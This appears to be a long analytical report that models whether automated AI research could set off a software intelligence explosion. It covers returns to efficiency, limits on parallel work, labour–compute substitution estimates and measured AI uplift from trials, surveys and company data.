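Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, but most estimates of r use training efficiency instead. Tadepalli recalculates the returns to account for inference efficiency. His main source is the price study by Gundlach and colleagues, which implies that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 1.17 a year. Because that estimate comes from few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the rate to 0.92. Dividing this by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

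Using the more relevant efficiency therefore doesn't put r clearly above or below 1. The inference figure alone would give an r of about 1.36. But the denominator leaves out experimental compute, and if total research effort triples each year, the pooled efficiency figure gives only 0.84.

A second difficulty is that more efficient AI isn't necessarily better at every part of research. Ord observes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks without such checks, even unlimited effective compute might not produce good work. If choosing research directions is one of these tasks, measured efficiency could grow very quickly while the choices hardly improved.

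The choice of measure can create an apparent explosion. If an AI system's success rate on some type of task rises to 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although nothing dramatic has happened. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, since an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Efficiency estimates based on time horizons could therefore exaggerate progress in research ability.

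### Many weaker researchers or one better one

Assuming that more researchers can substitute for better ones did little harm when the researchers were human, because the mix of abilities in a field changed slowly. But a laboratory could run millions of copies of an AI system that is worse than the laboratory's best staff at some essential task.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants often distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One said that most ideas are mediocre and a few have a large impact.

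How well quantity can replace quality depends on the shape of that tail. Suppose the values of a researcher's ideas follow a bell curve, and a stronger colleague's ideas are three standard deviations better on average. The weaker researcher needs a little over 400 ideas before the best can be expected to match the colleague's average idea. A gap of five standard deviations raises that number to about two million. With a heavier tail, having more ideas helps much more. For instance, if the best idea's value grows with the square root of the number of attempts, a hundred times as many ideas produce a best idea ten times as valuable. In both cases someone still has to recognise the best idea, and testing candidates takes compute.

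Tadepalli's division of research into tasks puts a number on how much quantity alone can achieve. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and L the number of human researchers. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort then can't exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%.

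Sustained acceleration requires this limit to rise quickly enough. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), the condition is

λ·μ / ((1 − σ)·β) > 1

Tadepalli estimates the left-hand side from the growth of METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths. In his calibration, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. His estimate is 3.45 after he removes the horizon growth that came from more training compute. The 95% interval from his simulations, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values below 1. Efficiency still looks like the tighter constraint because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

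This is a serious reply to the objection about quality, because it suggests that AI is gaining new abilities fast enough to avoid the bottleneck. However, it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A good research idea may take ten minutes and still be beyond any number of weaker researchers. Tadepalli also still treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable within each task, which he considers more acceptable than doing so for research as a whole. The assumption is probably safe for routine coding but much less so for choosing what to work on.

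A group that can match a stronger researcher may still be less efficient. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that a collective can outperform its members but need more total work than a single system with their combined resources, partly because organising the group takes work. A thousand copies of an AI system may therefore add less to research than one system with a thousand times the resources.

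Counting copies may understate the effect of automation. Ord calls the standard model a labour explosion because its AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound on that effect, since a laboratory could also direct research towards intelligence whenever that was more productive. If each generation of AI had better judgement than the last, research could accelerate even with an r below 1 for efficiency alone. Past data can't settle this because they include no period in which the average researcher's ability rose quickly.

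### A sudden jump in parallel effort

Human research effort grew gradually, so laboratories had time to develop the tools and organisation that larger teams need. Automation could quickly multiply effort a thousandfold. The effect of that increase would depend heavily on λ, which cannot be determined from the ratio of growth rates.

After a jump in research effort, the ratio r determines how far the burst of progress goes, but λ has a large effect on how quickly it starts. Suppose past data show that r is 2 and that efficiency has been doubling every year. These data fit λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but they also fit λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If research effort rises a thousandfold overnight and then stays constant, efficiency at first grows 1,000 times as fast under the first pair of values, and its next doubling takes about ten hours. Under the second pair, it grows only four times as fast, and the doubling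 takes about three months. In both cases efficiency rises a millionfold before its growth rate falls back to the old level.

The ten-hour doubling is also implausible because a single large experiment can take longer than ten hours. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard model goes wrong here because it puts no limit on how fast research can go at a given moment. In Trammell's example of a factory that makes robots, today's engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

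AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose an advance takes ten rounds, each with three weeks of work that a team can divide and one week of computation that it can't. The project takes 40 weeks. Unlimited researchers could cut that to ten weeks at best, a fourfold speed-up. The standard model with λ = 0.5 would predict a hundredfold speed-up from 10,000 times as much effort.

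In such a project λ is not constant. It is highest when the team is small and falls towards zero as the sequential steps come to account for most of the remaining time. An estimate from past data describes λ only at past team sizes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related point: a growing population of AI researchers would probably do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks on which extra researchers help less. To represent this, it considers an equation in which efficiency grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, S:

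g_A = θ · ln(S)

where θ is a constant. Going from a thousand researchers to a million then only doubles the growth rate, whereas a constant λ of 3/4, the paper's usual assumption, would multiply it by almost 180. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to efficiency, this equation becomes Ord's A·ln(A) case, which accelerates without becoming singular. But it leaves out the rising difficulty of ideas. With any constant β above zero, difficulty eventually outweighs the logarithm and growth slows down.

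Trammell thinks better simulators, faster chips and better ways of coordinating AI agents can all raise the limit on parallel work. He calls these parallelization technology. Effective research effort is then set by whichever is scarcer, the available researchers or the technology for using them together. He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two, which would explain why past data contain so little information about the limit.

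A simple formula shows what this does to the feedback loop. Let the most research effort that a laboratory can use at one time grow in proportion to A^q. Once AI supplies more effort than that, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λq−β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, past data collected below the limit would give an r of 2 whatever the value of q, but the outcomes after automation differ:

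| Growth of the limit, q | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of efficiency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +41% | Acceleration, as in the standard model |
| 0.75 | +19% | Slower acceleration |
| 0.5 | None | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | −16% | Slowdown |

Trammell describes the cases in the first three rows. In the third, automation may raise the growth rate considerably, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

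The best reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time rise in the limit, and he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But copies of today's AI systems also share the same biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

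Sunehag cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 agents working in parallel exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the report is accurate, thousands of agents can contribute to a single difficult problem. But we can't estimate λ from this case without knowing how long a thousand agents would have taken. The wait for training runs also limits much of AI research, but not mathematics.

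Because of Trammell's limit, the historical evidence could rule out an explosion in his model but couldn't establish one by itself. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, the software loop doesn't explode in his model or the standard one. If efficiency has grown faster, the outcome in his model also depends on how quickly laboratories learn to use more researchers at once.

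## Whether more AI researchers can make up for limited compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. If the stock of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce grows a thousandfold, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The strength of this objection depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and experimental compute. One study of AI companies produced two estimates of σ from the same data, 2.58 and −0.10.

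### The production function

Let L be cognitive labour, human and AI together, and E experimental compute, each relative to its starting level. Economists usually combine such inputs in a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here ρ is an exponent, not the correlation it stood for earlier. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at the starting point. For a laboratory that spends its money well, γ equals compute's share of research spending.

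If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and ρ is negative. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so research effort can't rise above γ^(1/ρ) times its starting level. If σ is 1, ρ is zero and the function becomes E^γ · L^(1−γ), so every doubling of labour raises research effort by the same percentage. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour could produce any amount of research even without experiments.

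Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises by these factors:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.20 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

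With ten times the labour, different values of σ lead to similar outcomes. The outcomes diverge only when labour becomes far more plentiful relative to compute, but AI companies' compute has been growing faster than their staff.

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. At σ = 0.7, it falls from 5 to 2.6 if compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, Ho and Whitfill's central value for OpenAI, and rises to 13 if compute accounts for one third. The weights still matter at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes σ = 1 for technological research in general and gives labour a weight of 0.7, its approximate share of US research spending. A thousandfold increase in labour then raises research effort about 126-fold, but only tenfold if labour's weight is one third, as at an AI laboratory.

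In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when growth explodes if AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple software loop. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each advance makes the next proportional gain easier. In that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

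A σ below 1 still allows a temporary acceleration. When AI does all the research, growth speeds up as long as r times the current elasticity of research effort with respect to labour exceeds 1. With equal weights, that elasticity starts at one half and falls as labour grows. If r is 3, the acceleration lasts until the AI workforce has doubled for a σ of 0.5, or grown about 30-fold for a σ of 0.83.

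### Inferring σ from what laboratories buy

When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more. Writing w for the wage and p for the price of compute:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

If the relative price of compute halves, the laboratory buys four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They allowed for constant differences between the companies and assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. They estimated σ at 2.58, so on this evidence labour and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, rising to 0.66 when they allowed for uncertainty in the data.

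This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models under study. But a test that settles a question about a small model may need far more compute for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which labour combines with the number of experiments that a laboratory can run near frontier scale, meaning the scale of its largest training runs:

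N = x · E/T

Here T is the compute for training released models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included.

The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows in proportion. With the larger standard error, the estimate is also consistent with values up to about 0.7, at which extra researchers could increase research effort up to fivefold if the two inputs have equal weights.

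### Why the definition of compute reverses the result

The same purchases can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical laboratory spends $1 million on staff and $1 million on research compute. The price of compute then halves, and the laboratory raises its compute budget to $4 million while its staff and their pay stay the same. It now has eight times as much compute per researcher after a twofold change in relative prices, which implies a σ of 3.

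Suppose frontier training runs grew tenfold over the same period. A frontier-scale experiment now costs five times as much as before, but the number the laboratory can afford per researcher has fallen by only a fifth. This implies a σ of about 0.14.

Similarly, at the four companies, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Wages fell as a share of spending, so the companies were spending relatively more on the other input. This is what we would expect with substitutes if that input is compute, which had become relatively cheaper, but with complements if it is experiments, which had become relatively more expensive.

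Whitfill and Wu give a statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. The companies may also have bought more compute because larger models worked better, not just because chips got cheaper. A regression that attributes all this growth to falling prices will overestimate σ.

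The frontier version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the ratio E/T constant, and the number of frontier experiments is then constant too if x is constant. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the same training compute series on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of the very close fit (an R² of 0.98).

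The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which would make the ratio nine to one, though the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because taking logarithms moves it into the constant term, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both estimates.

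The other data are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Reliable wage figures come from DeepMind's financial statements and those from OpenAI's early years, while most of the rest come from job postings and salary websites. Chip prices are rental rates and rest partly on guesses about which chips each company used. The analysis also treats all researchers as equally good.

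Whitfill and Wu checked their estimates in several ways (standard errors in brackets):

| Check | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
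| Local wages used as an outside cause of price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but one of the raw-compute estimates is 0.89, below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards isn't clearly above 1 either. So the evidence that researchers and compute are substitutes is more fragile than the main estimate suggests. The frontier estimates vary less, though this may be partly because of the assumption of a fixed ratio.

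Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anyone yet knows the right form for the function, because that form depends on how much intelligence contributes to research and on how AI systems differ from people.

### Research capital in the wider economy

Other fields have longer records of how researchers and their equipment work together. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ between research labour and research capital for the US economy from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications and labour by the hours of scientists, engineers and related occupations. They measured capital by adding up past investment in research and development, depreciated at 15% a year. They fitted the production function jointly with an equation for how costs divide between the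 two inputs.

The two best-fitting versions give σ estimates of 0.79 and 0.76, both significantly below 1. Other versions, which make different assumptions about how the productivity of each input changed over time, give estimates from 0.74 to 2.53 but fit the data much worse.

The two preferred estimates of σ are close, but they imply very different ceilings on research effort. With σ at 0.79 and a capital weight of one third, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 67-fold from the sample average. With σ at 0.76 and a capital weight of 0.42, the limit is only about 16-fold.

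Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas have become harder to find, but Growiec and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead lack the increasingly sophisticated equipment they need to find them. When they include capital, they find that overall research productivity fluctuates around a constant level. Part of the difference arises because Growiec and colleagues count new patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth. But if Growiec and colleagues are right, leaving equipment out of an estimate of β can make a shortage of equipment look like rising difficulty. The same error could affect estimates of r for AI that count only authors.

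It is doubtful that their σ applies to AI laboratories. Research investment in the national accounts includes researchers' pay, so their measure of capital partly counts past labour. Capital grew by 3.4% a year and labour by 2.1%, so capital per researcher roughly doubled over half a century. Automation could instead cut compute per researcher a thousandfold, and a σ that holds for a doubling may not hold for so large a fall.

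The national figure could also be too high for a single laboratory. A whole economy can respond to expensive equipment by shifting research towards fields that need less of it, while an AI company has fewer alternatives. But chips are more flexible than telescopes or particle accelerators, because a laboratory can switch them between experiments within minutes. The US data give some reason to expect that σ is below 1 for AI research too, but they are not enough to determine whether the ceiling is 5-fold or 50-fold.

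### Whether experiments have to grow with the frontier

Chan et al. call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do need this.

More AI researchers may not make up for limited compute, because small experiments can be badly misleading. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so a laboratory that tested it only on tiny models would have greatly underrated it. Other methods may look useful in small models but lose their advantage in large ones. If ideas for frontier models can be tested reliably only in runs close to frontier scale, a million AI researchers with enough compute for ten such runs can reliably test only ten ideas.

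The main reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Chan et al. point out that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and that further research could improve these predictions. But extrapolation has a mixed record so far. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken scaling rule until the Chinchilla rule corrected it, and small measurement errors greatly change Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated totals.

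In the notation of the frontier version, this is a dispute about x, the gain from extrapolating. A constant x, even one as large as a million, doesn't affect the estimate of σ or the conditions for an explosion. The bottleneck eases only if x keeps growing as AI improves. If better AI researchers learn to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller runs, a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of useful experiments.

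Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. Chan et al. cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Better selection helps most when the success rate is low. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a perfect judge of ideas would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. That is the largest possible gain from selection, because every experiment would then succeed. Further gains require experiments that use less compute or ideas that are more valuable.

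Some research needs few or no large experiments. Engineers can often check whether code runs faster by running it briefly, and a mathematical argument may need no test. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Many such gains could add up, but the chip soon limits how much faster the code can run. A new architecture could bring a much larger gain but is harder to test with little compute.

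These replies depend on AI labour being better than human labour, as well as more plentiful. Past data contain little information about the effect of better labour, because a laboratory could hire twice as many people but couldn't hire thousands who were all twice as good at choosing experiments. A low σ between compute and ordinary researchers is therefore compatible with a large benefit from exceptional ones. A low σ is a stronger argument against gains from running more copies of an AI system that is no more capable than today's.

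### What a static function leaves out

The CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, not how a laboratory reallocates its chips over time or how better algorithms make the same chips more productive. Critics of the bottleneck argument therefore think a low σ is less decisive than it looks.

Reallocating chips has a limited effect on its own. Suppose a laboratory uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights. If AI researchers come to need 100 times less compute and the split stays the same, research effort roughly doubles. The laboratory then has more researchers than it can use well, and moving chips to experiments until they take about 91% of the total would raise effort to 3.3 times its original level. Even if AI researchers needed no compute and every chip ran experiments, effort would reach only four times its original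 level, compared with twice if the split stayed the same.

Algorithmic progress could remove the compute bottleneck if it also reduced the compute needed for experiments. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the compute needed for each experiment and each AI researcher. The same chips then support twice as many of both, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for acceleration is again r = 1. The relevant r would be the one for labour and compute together, such as the 0.96 that follows from OpenAI's inputs, with no reduction for labour's share.

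The objection to this argument is that laboratories may use the gains to train better models. Suppose a frontier training run takes 100 units of compute and efficiency doubles. If the laboratory trains a better model with the same 100 units, an experiment at the new frontier still takes 100 units. Chan et al. note that efficiency gains do not remove the bottleneck by themselves if they reduce the compute needed for training and experiments in the same proportion.

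The laboratory could instead keep the quality of its models constant for a time, run two experiments with the compute that one would otherwise take, and use what it learned to make a larger improvement later. This works only if the lessons carry over to better models, and whether they do is part of the dispute about extrapolation.

A single parameter can represent the possibilities in between. Let A be the efficiency of running AI researchers, and suppose that the number of useful experiments on a fixed stock of chips grows in proportion to A^q. If σ is below 1 and q is below 1, experiments become the scarce input and research effort eventually grows in proportion to A^q. Growth then keeps accelerating only if:

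r · q > 1

This condition has the same form as the one for Trammell's limit on parallel work, with experiments in place of coordination. If every experiment has to keep up with the frontier, q is zero and acceleration ends. If q is 0.5, r has to exceed 2 for acceleration to continue.

Past efficiency gains give a rough estimate of q for a laboratory that keeps the quality of its models constant. Most experiments are training runs, while AI researchers run on inference compute. Training efficiency for language models has grown by an estimated factor of 2.1 to 3.5 a year, and inference efficiency by a factor of 3.2, according to the price study of open-weight models. Dividing the continuous growth rate of training efficiency by that of inference efficiency gives a q between about 0.6 and 1.1. At the lower end of that range, r would have to exceed about 1.6.

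These figures probably overstate q for a period of fixed compute, since some of the gains in training efficiency appeared only because training runs were growing. Whitfill and Wu's data hold the ratio of research compute to training compute constant, so they can't be used to find a better value. Chan et al. conclude that only more data can settle the question. Tadepalli models only the replacement of human labour by AI, and leaves to later work how chips are divided between training, experiments and AI researchers.

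## How much better AI raises research output

High returns to research aren't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if more capable AI adds little to research effort. The self-improvement parameter, ε(R,C), is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability. Nobody has measured it directly. Trials, surveys and company records mostly measure how much faster people finish tasks with AI, and this speedup usually overstates how much more research they do. On this evidence, the parameter has probably been too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, but it seems to be rising.

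### The threshold per point of capability

For a self-sustaining acceleration, the three factors in the condition of Cunningham and colleagues have to multiply to more than 1:

r · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set C equal to e^ECI. One more ECI point then raises ln C by 1, so ε(R,C) is roughly the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. ε(C,A) is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

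They set r to 1, on the assumption that efficiency and research effort each triple every year. For the third factor, they compare the ECI scores of models with the compute used to train them. A model gains about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal proportional increase in compute. The condition becomes:

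1 × ε(R,C) × 6.5 > 1, so ε(R,C) > 0.15

Each ECI point would therefore have to add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

Actual gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. They use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 without adjusting it, although they think it is very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, that uplift is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The three factors multiply to 0.56, so by this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

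An r above about 1.8 would reverse that conclusion. At r = 2.1, which corresponds to their highest estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold is 1/(2.1 × 6.5) = 0.073, or about 7% per point, and 9% exceeds it.

However, an r of 2.1 is hard to reconcile with an ε(C,A) of 6.5. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and each 2.7-fold rise added 6.5 points, better algorithms alone would add 15 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add another 9 or 10. But Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points in total. To match that, ε(C,A) would have to be about 4.2 or less, which puts the threshold back at 11% or more. This check is rough, because Anthropic's training compute may have grown at a different rate. Still, it suggests that a higher estimate of efficiency growth should usually come with a lower ε(C,A), so the reversal is less likely than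 the simple calculation implies.

### Why faster tasks overstate research gains

People change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks, so METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had AI, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the rise in the value of their work. If people divide their time well, the rise in value lies between the two time savings.

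Suppose a researcher writes documents, which take an hour each, and computer programs, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a program to one hour and doesn't affect the documents. Suppose also that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of programs. The best plan is to spend half of an eight-hour day on each, with or without AI. AI speeds up the old mix of work by a factor of 1.7. It speeds up the new mix, four documents and four programs, by a factor of 3, because that work would have taken 24 hours without AI. But the value of the day's work rises by a factor of only 2.2.

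The gap widens when AI makes a task so easy that people start doing it for little benefit. METR calls this a Cadillac task. For example, a researcher may have an agent build an interactive display of results that would have taken a week by hand. This saves a lot of time but hardly advances the research. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind the three measures. The ordering of these measures can fail when people misjudge where AI helps them or use it because they enjoy it.

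Research also depends on experimental compute, so even a correct estimate of how much AI raises the value of a researcher's work overstates the gain in research effort as a whole. Kwa (2026) cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift in labour then speeds up research by a factor of 2.1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of labour's share of spending at OpenAI is one third, and using that as labour's exponent lowers the factor to 1.6.

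### Trials and surveys of technical workers

METR's first trial, run from February to June 2025, remains the best-known experiment on AI uplift. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools tested are now more than a year old, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a reason to distrust later self-reports.

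In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup.

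Surveys don't have this problem, but they depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times, which is consistent with people shifting towards tasks that AI speeds up. On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

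METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

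A third method uses records of what people did with AI. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code reduced the time seven of its staff spent on tasks in January 2026 by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The estimate covers only tasks for which they used Claude Code, which they chose partly because AI was good at them. METR treats the estimate as a soft upper limit and believes that the true gain in productivity was much smaller.

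### What AI companies report about themselves

The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic polled about 130 of its staff on Slack in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. METR suspects that respondents to such polls think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the measure most likely to exaggerate the gain. The poll was also about a different model from Opus 4.8, where the 16-point gain ends, so dividing one figure by the other gives only an approximate result.

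In the same system card, Anthropic is much more cautious about its research as a whole, concluding that AI's effect falls well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress and that the gains are mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this conclusion. The conclusion is compatible with the poll, since even a true fourfold uplift for researchers would only roughly double the overall pace under Greenblatt's rule.

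Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that this would raise researchers' output by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8, if they used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else. Some of his METR colleagues dispute his conclusions.

The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers must have cut their coding time, so AI must have made them 23 times faster at coding to produce that much code. Their output then rises 2.75-fold because they have more time for other work. If code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 3), researchers now spend nearly all their time coding, so a 4.2-fold coding speed-up is enough, and their output rises 3.07-fold.

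Kwa's larger worry is that a line of code may be worth less than before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. The uplift is about 2 after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with important code than with routine code. His central estimate is 2.5, which corresponds to an overall research speed-up of about 1.7 under Greenblatt's rule.

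According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Claude's 80% share of the code doesn't measure how much more research the company does. If writing code took half a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish only twice as fast.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure the increase in output. If Claude did 26% of a fixed set of tasks without any human time, and people spread their time over the rest, output would rise by about 35%. The gain would be smaller if Claude needed supervision,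 and larger if it also did useful work that people would never have had time for.

OpenAI's main published measure tracks an input to research, compute. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The growth shows that OpenAI finds coding agents worth the compute, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

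The level of that spending could provide a separate estimate of the parameter. Cunningham and colleagues model AI labour as K·C^γ, where K is inference compute for research and γ describes how far better AI can stand in for more of it. If the company spends its money well, then:

ε(R,C) = γ · S_K

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to K. Older estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. To reach the threshold of 15% per point, inference would have to take between half and all of research spending. At r = 2.1, it would have to take between a quarter and a half. If the true share, which no company publishes, is 10%, each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort.

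The table converts the main uplift figures into gains per ECI point. The conversion uses the same assumptions as the calibration, that there was no uplift in February 2025 and that ECI has risen 16 points since then.

| Evidence | Who supplied it | Uplift | Gain per point if research effort rises equally | Gain per point if labour's exponent is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | Technical workers | 1.4 times | 2.1% | 1.2% |
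| METR's survey, highest median for value | Technical workers | 2 times | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | Anthropic's records, Kwa's model | 2.5 times | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Anthropic's poll | Anthropic's staff | 4 times | 8.7% | 4.8% |

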